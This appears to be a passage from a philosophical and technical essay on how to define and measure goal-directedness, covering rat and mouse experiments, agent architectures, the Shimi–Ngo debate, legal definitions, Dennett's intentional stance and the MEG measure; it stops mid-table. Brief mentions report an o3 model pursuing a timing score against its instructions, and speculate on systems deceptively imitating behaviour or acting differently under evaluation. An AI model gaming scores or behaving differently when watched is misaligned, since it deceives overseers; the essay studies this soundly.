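Okasha describes one way a representation could produce goal-directed behaviour. The system has an inner state that stands for the goal, compares it with the actual state, and then changes the actual state. A thermostat does this with the setting on its dial. Unless the representation account demands something richer, the thermostat has an explicit goal. The ball and the tree do not, and neither does the system that regulates water in mammals' blood, at least as Bedau describes it.

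Flint's square-root program is harder to classify. Its memory does not contain the value 1.414 until it finishes. It starts with a formula for the slope, which determines which way it moves and when it stops. It has a test for success but no description of the successful state. Similarly, a chess program can detect checkmate but starts with no description of the particular mating position it will reach, out of the many possible. It would be odd to deny for that reason that the chess program represents its goal, so a usable test should probably be enough to count as representing one.

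Finding the inner state may still not be enough to identify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so nothing inside the mouse represents cheese. They also describe an astronaut who is heading for the Evening Star and has to learn from an astronomer that it is Venus. In both cases, the goal depends partly on the outside world. They add that different systems may implement the same goal in completely different ways, which makes the goal hard to recognise from a system's internal workings. This difficulty also affects experiments on neural networks.

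### Habit and goal in rats

Psychologists have a behavioural test for whether an animal acts on a representation of what it will get. Okasha takes the reasoning behind it from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who held that an action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to whether the outcome is currently a goal for the animal.

In the usual version, called outcome devaluation, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat the pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it no longer wants them. Finally the rat returns to the lever, but pressing now delivers nothing. The pellets must be withheld because otherwise the rat could learn from experience that pressing had become unpleasant. Without them, a rat that presses less must be combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings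 pellets and that the pellets are bad.

Christopher Adams, who worked with Dickinson, published a classic experiment of this kind in 1982. Some rats had earned 100 pellets by pressing, and others had earned 500. In each group, Adams compared rats that had become ill after eating the pellets with rats whose illness was unconnected to them. Learning to dislike the pellets reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100, but made no clear difference in those that had earned 500. Practice had turned an action that depended on its outcome into a habit.

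The tendency account has an awkward implication here. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food is devalued counts as more robust than one that stops, because its behavior has persisted through one more disturbance, yet it no longer seems to be pressing to get the food. The representation account makes a more useful distinction, because an observer can use it to predict which rats will stop pressing when the pellets lose their appeal, even though both kinds look alike during training.

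Dickinson's second criterion is that the animal must be sensitive to the causal connection between action and reward. For example, if pressing a lever stops bringing food and another action starts to, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha finds the second too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else. He doubts that any fully explicit behavioural criterion will work, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect.

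### Neurons that track progress

Recordings from the brain offer more direct evidence. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice on a three-by-three grid maze. Water appeared at four of the nine locations in a fixed order, then the sequence repeated. Once a mouse had mastered one sequence, the researchers moved the rewards to create a new one. Nine of the mice went through 40 such tasks.

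The mice learned the pattern as well as where the rewards were. On the first trial of a new task, experienced mice, but not inexperienced ones, took the shortest route from the fourth reward back to the first more often than chance would predict, although they had never made that trip in that task.

The researchers then recorded from neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74 per cent of the neurons tracked how far the mouse had got toward its next reward. One cell might fire early in each leg of the journey and another just before the end, wherever the reward was and whichever route the mouse took. The pattern stretched for long legs and shrank for short ones. Speed, elapsed time and distance did not explain it.

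Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that mice "do not need to represent a goal explicitly in order to reach it". On their reading, the mice instead represent progress through a structure that can lead to several outcomes.

The experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues does not show that an animal can pursue a goal without representing it. Some of the cells they recorded fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, such as a visit to a certain place. They conclude that these cells together act as a memory that holds the whole sequence of coming steps and yields the right action at each one. A memory of where to go next is at least close to a representation of a goal. They also recorded from only one part of the brain, so the location of the next reward could be stored elsewhere. The finding is better evidence that a goal need not be stored in the brain as a single item, separate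 from the means of reaching it.

### Explicit goals in software

A programmer can decide whether an agent will have an explicit goal. In belief-desire-intention designs, the program keeps separate records of its beliefs, possible goals, and commitments. In each cycle, it updates its beliefs from its sensors, considers which goals are now possible, commits to one, and carries out the next step of a plan for reaching it. It drops the commitment when it reaches the goal or when the goal becomes impossible. The design borrows from a philosophical theory of action in which, as Rajcic and Søgaard put it, a person's inner states cause their actions.

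Suppose an artificial mouse has a map of its maze and an entry reading "be at the cheese", and it uses both to plan a route. A programmer can read or delete the entry, or change it to "be at the exit", in which case the mouse will use the same map to plan a different route.

A reactive mouse has only rules that connect a stimulus to a response, such as turning toward the side where the smell of cheese is stronger. In an open grid, it reaches the cheese just as reliably. But it may get stuck in a dead end separated from the cheese by only a wall, because every move away makes the smell weaker. Sending it to the exit instead would require new rules.

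*Defining AI Agents* reviews the long argument between supporters of these two approaches. An agent that reasons over an inner model needs someone to translate the real world into symbols accurately and in time to be useful, which is difficult. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the leading advocate of reactive designs, thought intelligence develops through an agent's interaction with its environment, not through proving theorems. However, a purely reactive agent can handle only situations its designer considered in advance. Many researchers settled on hybrids, which use rules to respond quickly and plan when necessary.

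A system can reach an end without an explicit goal, but an explicit goal makes the end much easier to change. Language-model agents complicate this comparison because their instructions are written in plain words but may not guide what they do. The o3 model that METR tested had such instructions and pursued the timing score anyway. A goal written down in a system is explicit only if the system uses it to choose what to do.

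### Shimi and Ngo on behaviour and cognition

AI safety researchers have also debated this question. Adam Shimi argued that they care about goal-directedness because they want to predict how safe an AI system will be and how well it will compete with alternatives, and that both depend only on what the system does. He concluded that goal-directedness should also depend only on behaviour, so that two systems that act identically in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table.

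Shimi was open to examining a system's internals. Nobody can observe a system in every environment, so its code or network may be the only practical guide to what it would do. On this view, the internals are evidence about goal-directedness but not part of its definition.

Richard Ngo replied by comparing goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry is useful because angry people are more likely to throw a punch. But two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for instance because one is tired and goes to bed. People can also pretend to be angry. Ngo thought that defining anger by behaviour would miss much of what it is, and that the same was true of goal-directedness. Shimi answered that if two people would act identically in all circumstances, the difference between real and pretended anger is irrelevant to predicting a punch.

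Another participant objected to Shimi's argument that even if danger depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness may be one of the causes of that behaviour, and a cause need not be defined by its effects. This objection seems right. Shimi conceded to Ngo that the original argument probably failed, but still wanted to assign the same degree of goal-directedness to systems that behave identically.

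Ngo's other example was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The full program searches through many possible continuations of a game and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network judges positions without searching, and is very good at Go by itself. Ngo argued that it would be hard to tell from play alone that the two think in different ways, but that knowing this is very useful for predicting what each will do in a position nobody has seen it play.

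The example supports Ngo's claim that cognition matters, but it is not a case of one system having a representation of its goal and the other lacking one. Both evaluate positions by how promising they are for winning, and the difference is in how much they look ahead. Ngo's own account of goal-directedness reflects this broader interest. It consists of six abilities, all of them matters of degree:

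- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, which means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, meaning that distant and long-term effects can influence the choice;
- coherence, so that the whole system works toward the plan it judges best;
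- flexibility in changing plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the properties on Ngo's list. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism. An earlier definition of optimisers required an "explicitly represented" objective, but Ngo avoided this requirement because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Shimi doubted that this removed the difficulty. A system that judges plans by their outcomes needs something to judge them by, so Ngo's list still seems to require an objective implicitly. Ngo accepted that there was more to clarify, and suggested that the system has to represent the value of its available choices.

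In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called some of the earlier writing confused and credited Ngo's comments with prompting further thought. Shimi's revised position is closer to Dennett's, in that it involves ascribing beliefs and desires to a system from its behaviour and circumstances. Shimi also accepted that checking for goal-directedness will probably require knowing the system's structure. A reader asked about deception, since a system with a goal could temporarily imitate almost any behaviour. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but was not sure that anyone could detect the deception beforehand.

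Much of the disagreement between Shimi and Ngo disappears if "behaviour" includes what a system would do in situations that never arise. The two noughts-and-crosses programs play identically under the normal rules, but Shimi's definition can still separate them because they play differently when the rules are reversed. Only a lookup table covering every possible situation would force a choice between the two views, and Ngo considers such a table too remote from experience to shape an everyday concept. People assessing a real system have only a limited record of its behaviour. Ngo's advice is more useful to them, and Shimi's later position largely agrees with it.

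### Objectives in law and the Functional Intentionality Test

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing between the accounts. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision replaced this with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase.

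The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 describe explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that a developer encodes directly in the system, for example as a cost function to minimise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may come from its training data or its interaction with its environment. The OECD's explanatory memorandum gives the example of a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without knowing that their purpose is to protect lives.

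The guidelines distinguish explicit from implicit objectives by what the developer stated, whereas philosophers usually distinguish them by what the system represents. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, the developers explicitly rewarded the network for reaching the cheese, but it went to the corner. Under the guidelines, reaching the corner would be an implicit objective even if researchers found a clear representation of it inside the network. "Implicit" in the Act therefore does not mean "not represented", and a regulator can apply the law without first determining what the system represents.

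The legal scholars Chiappetta and Mahari rely on behaviour more openly. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes measuring how far an AI system functions like something that acts intentionally, without claiming that the system is conscious or has legal rights. According to Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, the reasoning is that courts already infer intent from conduct, patterns and context, because they have no direct access to anyone's mind.

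An evaluator gives the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: purpose (P), meaning a stable objective; foresight (F), meaning anticipation of consequences; volition (V), meaning action it initiates without a prompt; temporal commitment (T), meaning persistence over time and through interruptions; and coherence (C), meaning consistency between means and ends. The overall score is their average:

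FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and the next levels start at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Higher levels are meant to bring more supervision or tighter limits on what the system may do. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being told to, and continues the work over several drafts. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, and recommend that the lawyer approve key clauses.

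Because the five dimensions count equally, different systems can reach the same level. A system that scored 0 on volition and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and join the contract assistant at level 3, even though it never acted without a prompt. The separate scores are probably more informative than the average, and Chiappetta and Mahari suggest using them to decide which ability to restrict. They describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. They don't know how well different evaluators would agree, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

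The test scores observable behaviour, so it cannot show whether a system represents its goal. In an open grid, the reactive mouse that follows the smell to the cheese could get the same score for purpose as the mouse that plans a route.

Experiments that change the inside of a system could help with such cases. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". For the artificial mice, one such test might be to change "be at the cheese" to "be at the exit". This change redirects the planning mouse without affecting its skill at getting through mazes. The reactive mouse has no goal entry to change, and altering one of its rules is more likely to make it worse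 at finding cheese than to send it somewhere else.

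## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

Editing a goal entry is a good test for an artificial mouse whose code anyone can read, but with most systems an observer has only behaviour to go on. On the prediction account, behaviour is enough, because having a goal means being predictable in a certain way. The account comes from Dennett, who distinguished three stances an observer can take toward a system.

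- **Physical stance:** the observer predicts the system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- **Design stance:** the observer assumes that the parts do their jobs, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it.
- **Intentional stance:** the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly.

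Assuming that a strong chess program wants to win helps an opponent predict its play, whereas no opponent could predict its moves from the currents in its chips. The assumption rules out terrible moves and usually predicts the right winner, though not always the exact move. Dennett called this way of predicting a system, by treating it as having beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. He thought that any system the stance reliably predicts does have beliefs and desires, and that having them consists in nothing more.

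People very readily treat systems as if they had goals. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA grew attached to it after short conversations, although the program only followed a few simple rules to pick out keywords and turn typed sentences back into questions. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raises the cynical possibility that we ascribe goals to whatever we don't yet understand. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they had better explanations. Ascribing a goal might therefore reflect only the observer's ignorance, but if assuming the goal accurately predicts new behaviour, the goal might be a fact about the system. To tell which is the case, we need to know how accurate the predictions are and what to compare them with.

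### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared describing a system as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with describing it as an agent, which chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Any system fits both descriptions, so they asked which one predicts its behaviour better without being more complicated.

Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without searching ahead, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is six words and the network's mechanical description is a huge list of numbers.

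Orseau and colleagues tried this out on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moved around the grid along paths that the experimenters chose. The device hypothesis covered every rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of square ahead, which comes to about 280 trillion rules before allowing for errors. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one per balloon, and allowed for any rate of mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all its versions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

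P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The results below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
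| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change | Depends on the agent model |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by a little |

A system can be inefficient and still clearly be an agent. The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. For the clumsy trip to the blue balloon, the ratio is nearly 100,000, because that balloon is hard to reach and the path contains many more moves.

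The verdicts depend heavily on what the observer puts on each list. The only goals listed were balloons, so the method could not consider that the triangle that turns at walls might have the goal of avoiding walls. For the random path, assuming that all four moves are equally likely at every step gives a figure of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 for 100 moves, which is better than the figure for either hypothesis. The method nevertheless gave a 92 per cent probability of a device, because it had no option for "neither".

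Comparing agent and device descriptions also raises a theoretical problem if "device" can mean any computer program and shorter programs count as more probable. One such program is a general-purpose planner, so anything that can be described as an agent can also be described as a device by writing out the planner. This adds only a fixed length to the description, which limits the advantage the agent description can have. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

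### Measuring the advantage over chance

MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better the goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is how random a policy is. For the mouse that starts midway between two possible cheese locations, the calculation has five steps.

1. Draw a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what. The side the cheese is on affects where the mouse goes, and both of these affect whether it gets the cheese.
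2. Choose which variable to treat as the decision (the mouse's move) and a candidate utility function (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
3. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. See how well each of these policies predicts the real mouse, and keep the best.
5. Subtract how well one would do by treating every move as equally likely.

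The third step uses the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility. For example, a mouse can have an expected utility of 0.6 by going to the cheese 80 per cent of the time on either side, or by always going to it on the left and only 60 per cent of the time on the right. The measure uses the first policy because it is more random. The second would add an assumption about left and right that the goal doesn't justify. Because the measure considers every level of success, not just the best, a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese can still count as pursuing it.

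In symbols, with π for the system's actual policy and M for the set of policies found in step 3,

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln (1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. In each one, s is the information available to the system, d is the option it takes, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Because the logarithms are natural, the result is in nats, and one fair choice between two options corresponds to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

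When there is a single decision, the policies in M have a simple form. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is a number called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best option. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor has β = ln 2. Going to the cheese then has weight 2 and going away has weight ½, so the probability of going to the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8, as it should be. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

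0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has an MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
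| 60% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always | 1 | 0.69 |

The scores are perhaps easiest to understand as evidence. Over ten independent trials, the 80 per cent mouse typically gives 1.9 nats of evidence, meaning its behaviour is about seven times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as by chance. For a perfect mouse over the same number of trials, the behaviour is 1,024 times as probable.

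The mouse that favours the left also scores 0.19. An observer who knew its habits could predict its behaviour better than this score reflects, but MEG leaves out the extra predictability because it has nothing to do with the cheese.

In the first row of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour was an accident, and avoiding the cheese every time is not accidental. They also offer an optional correction that makes the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance, which would give this mouse a score of −0.69. I think most users of the measure would want this correction, since it is misleading to describe a mouse that always avoids cheese as strongly directed toward it.

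### Three proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties, each of which rules out a possible defect.

- **Rescaling the utility function makes no difference.** If U is the utility function, then aU + b gives the same score for any a other than zero and any b. A simpler method would plug U straight into the formula for the model policy with β fixed at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would then improve the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor the cheese had changed. The proof allows a to be negative, so it also covers the mouse that avoids cheese.
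- **The score has limits.** It is never below zero, and a policy that chooses completely at random scores exactly zero. It is never above the sum of ln n over all the decisions, and a policy that is the only best one, or the only worst one, reaches that maximum. A task with more decisions has a higher maximum, so raw scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.
- **A system gets no score for what it cannot influence.** If the decisions have no effect on the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy at that level is pure chance, so the measure compares chance with itself and gives zero.

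### The CliffWorld experiments

A task with many steps is harder because the value of a move depends on later moves. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and adjusts β, raising it while the real system does better than the model policy and lowering it while the system does worse. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, a second version also searches for one, represented by a small neural network.

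MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. In three moves out of ten, wind blows it an extra square upward. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In the first experiment, the agent moved at random some of the time. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats when 10 per cent of steps were random, 0.20 at 50 per cent, and close to zero from 60 per cent upward. When the algorithm could search for a utility function, MEG fell from 26.1 to about 0.1.

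The drop at the start of the range is surprisingly large, given that an agent that made no mistakes scored 37.8 in the second experiment. A likely reason is that the model policies err mostly where mistakes lose little utility, whereas this agent erred just as often beside the cliff. Its falls lowered its average utility to a level that a fairly random policy could also reach, and such a policy predicts the agent's many sensible moves poorly. A system may therefore have a low MEG because it makes mistakes that the model policies rarely make, rather than because it lacks the goal.

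In the second experiment the agent always played optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG with a search for the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Larger goals are easier to reach, so reaching them is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. The scores for the true reward mostly fall as the goal grows, with a small rise at the end. The search keeps finding a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the true reward's. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its results are lower bounds on the best score.

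The experiments were small and ran on a laptop. The method also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough to compute MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the method to become impractical in large environments.

### Any behaviour maximises something

If a robot lies on the floor and twitches, we can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the robot makes exactly the twitch it does make, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 whenever it does anything else. The robot maximises this function perfectly. We can define such a function for every possible behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do.

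Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) used this point against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument begins with an agent that would pay a penny to swap a pear for a plum, another to swap the plum for a fig, and a third to swap the fig for a pear. A trader could take three pennies from it and leave it with the pear it started with. Agents whose preferences fit a utility function are safe from such trades. According to the argument, a very capable AI would presumably not lose money this way, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals, possibly dangerous ones.

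Shah objects to the last step. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility, but that gives no reason to fear it. Further argument or evidence is needed to show that an AI's utility function will concern results in the world.

The first step has critics too. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

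Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but thinks this matters less than it seems. We want to know how future AI systems are likely to behave, and coherence could affect that without ruling any behaviour out.

Grace also points out that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go up a mountain or to the sea. Neither car moves, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Or suppose an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then gives up everything except evenings to pay $6. An outsider could invent a utility function that this sequence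 maximises. But if the program's actual goal is for its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week and has a reason to change.

Such changes could come from the agent, from its makers, or from competition with agents that waste less. Grace expects them to leave an agent with roughly the same preferences but less conflict between them. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who wants something different gets less done than one that keeps to a plan. An agent that stops working against itself should therefore push harder toward whatever it already wanted, and is unlikely to come to value one particular sequence of twitches.

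This is a good reply to anyone who takes Shah to have shown that coherence is irrelevant. But it assumes an agent that already has preferences, so it explains how a weakly goal-directed system might become strongly goal-directed, but not where the first preferences come from. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pull toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also separates the two points. It treats the pull as a possibility and agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

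For AI systems, training is probably a more direct reason than coherence theorems to expect goals that concern results. A developer who rewards finished tasks gives no reward for going round in circles, even if someone could invent a utility function that favours it. This is an empirical claim about how companies train their systems, and it doesn't depend on the theorems.

### Restricting the utility functions

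The obvious way to avoid triviality is to count only some utility functions as goals. There are several ways to do this, each with a drawback.

MacDermott and colleagues don't allow the utility function to depend on the system's own actions. If the robot's twitches don't move it, it can't influence its position, so its MEG for position is zero. Without this restriction, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would be uninformative. However, the restriction also excludes some real goals that concern actions, such as a dancer's goal of making the movements in a routine.

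Another way is to prefer simple utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals, and considers when it is a good idea to model a system as a utility maximiser. This is rarely a good idea for the twitching robot, because the utility function has to list the right twitch for every situation and is as long as a description of the behaviour itself. "Get the cheese" is much shorter than a list of everything the mouse does. But some simple rules don't seem to be goals. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, also by Shah, gives the example of an agent that picks actions whose names start with the letter A. Shah thinks this very short rule should not count as a goal, but admits to having no theory that separates it from a goal like human well-being.

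A third approach looks at what would happen if the system's actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* describes a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. This test would also exclude a robot that twitched in the same way whatever happened. MacDermott and colleagues object that the formal version of the test requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and that the same causal model can contain an agent with the labels and none without them. They also wanted to measure degrees of goal-directedness, while the test gives only a yes or a no.

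Under any of these restrictions, most behaviour no longer counts as perfectly goal-directed. But the observer must still choose the variables, the language that determines what is simple, or the labels, depending on the restriction.

### Five expectations

Five expectations recur in what AI safety researchers have written about goal-directedness, and they make a useful checklist for any measure of it.

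- Only some utility functions, or things of some other kind, should count as goals.
- Goals should explain behaviour, and should do so better than a mechanical description as goal-directedness increases.
- A goal-directed system should adapt when its circumstances change.
- It should take account of distant consequences.
- It should need only a little ability to reach its goal, but should pursue it more efficiently the more goal-directed it is.

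MEG meets the first if the observer chooses the variables sensibly. It only half meets the second, because it compares goals with chance and not with a mechanical description. Suppose an observer treats each movement of a ball in a valley as a decision between left and right. The goal of being at the bottom predicts every movement, so the ball scores 0.69 nats per movement, as much as the perfect mouse. The third proved property doesn't exclude the ball, because its movements do affect where it ends up. Orseau and colleagues' method can handle this case, because the mechanical description "roll downhill" is at least as simple as any goal. Using both comparisons would help anyone worried about the equilibrium objection.

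MEG does worst on the third expectation, because it measures prediction only in the situations that the observer tested. For Langosco and colleagues' maze network, "get the cheese" and "get to the corner" would have had the same score throughout training. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. They suggest measuring MEG again after deliberately changing the environment.

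Not everyone shares the fourth expectation. It comes mainly from worries about AI systems that make long-term plans, and a system that looks only one step ahead satisfies Dennett's account. Under MEG, if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without waiting, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent cares about anything later.

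The mouse's score rises as its success improves from chance. A mouse that tries hard but does no better than chance therefore scores zero, the same as one that isn't trying. Telling the two apart requires a measure that corrects for what the agent is able to do.

### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim that no measure is objective with a series of awkward cases for MEG.

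In the first, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so they say that random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes an agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. The third proved property answers this, because it implies that the mouse's MEG for cheese is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but MEG measures evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none. The opposite case is more troubling, because a hungry mouse that searches every passage for cheese also scores zero, although it seems to have the goal, just as Okasha's salmon does on its way to a stream that has dried up. An observer would have to put the mouse in a maze with cheese to find the evidence.

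They also imagine a stone that wants cheese, but concede that the properties they proved may already cover this case. The stone has only one option, so its goal-directedness can be at most ln 1, which is zero.

Next they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer depends on how one draws the model, because the mouse's choices still lead to different states along the way. As stated, the third property applies only if the diagram has no path from the decision to the utility, and someone could draw one. But the proof works whenever all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is again zero if the utility depends only on being swallowed. The score could be positive if the utility also depended on how quickly the mouse arrived, but that would be reasonable because the mouse would then have some influence over the result.

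The objection about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. A mouse that goes for cheese may or may not go for cream cheese, and presumably would not be satisfied with the legal rights to a piece of cheese. One can always add another condition to a goal and ask whether the system was pursuing the more specific goal.

MEG handles one case in CliffWorld badly. When the goal covered four squares, the agent scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for and 35.4 for the narrower reward that the search found. Going by the higher score, a researcher would conclude that the agent wanted only the nearest squares. Blocking those squares could help, because if the agent then went to the others, the wider goal would predict its behaviour better. But this works only for descriptions that make different predictions in some situation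 a researcher can create, and there will always be some that don't.

The last case has two mice and one piece of cheese. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and they move at the same time. Each decision now affects the other, so the causal diagram has a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. If the mice are competing, the first may also move away from the cheese as a bluff. The second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to think. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods from game theory can handle some of this, but that the amount of computation grows exponentially.

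The loop seems avoidable, because two simultaneous moves can't each depend on having seen the other. A more careful diagram would have each mouse respond to the other's previous move. An observer measuring one mouse can then treat the second, with its habits, as part of the environment. A bluff that works will raise the first mouse's expected utility, so the model policies can include it. This gets harder if the second mouse learns from the first, since changing the first mouse's policy then also changes its environment. The objection about cost still applies, and it matters for AI systems that work with people and with one another. The observer could also treat both mice as one system with a single set of decisions. The same choice comes up when one is a person and the other a machine.

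Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases, and from a separate experiment on reading goals out of neural networks, that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right one. Dennett's account doesn't require a score to describe the system alone either, since it allows several good interpretations of the same behaviour.

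Everyone who uses the same maze, variables and utility function will calculate the same score for the same behaviour. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, for example, scores 0.19 nats. Someone who suspects that the mouse is looking for yellow things can calculate a score for that goal too. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, that score will also be 0.19 nats.

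## Tests of goal-directedness in language-model agents

When a language-model agent does poorly on a task, it may lack the ability to do the task or may not be using the ability it has. MEG has a similar limitation, since it can't distinguish a mouse that often misses the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell from one that misses it because it has only a mild interest in cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

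GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

where each score is an average over many attempts. Suppose that two agents each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks, and can find out the blocks' heights only by measuring them. The numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Random choice | Full use of ability | Actual tower | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
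| A, which can measure well | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16 cm | 0.5 |
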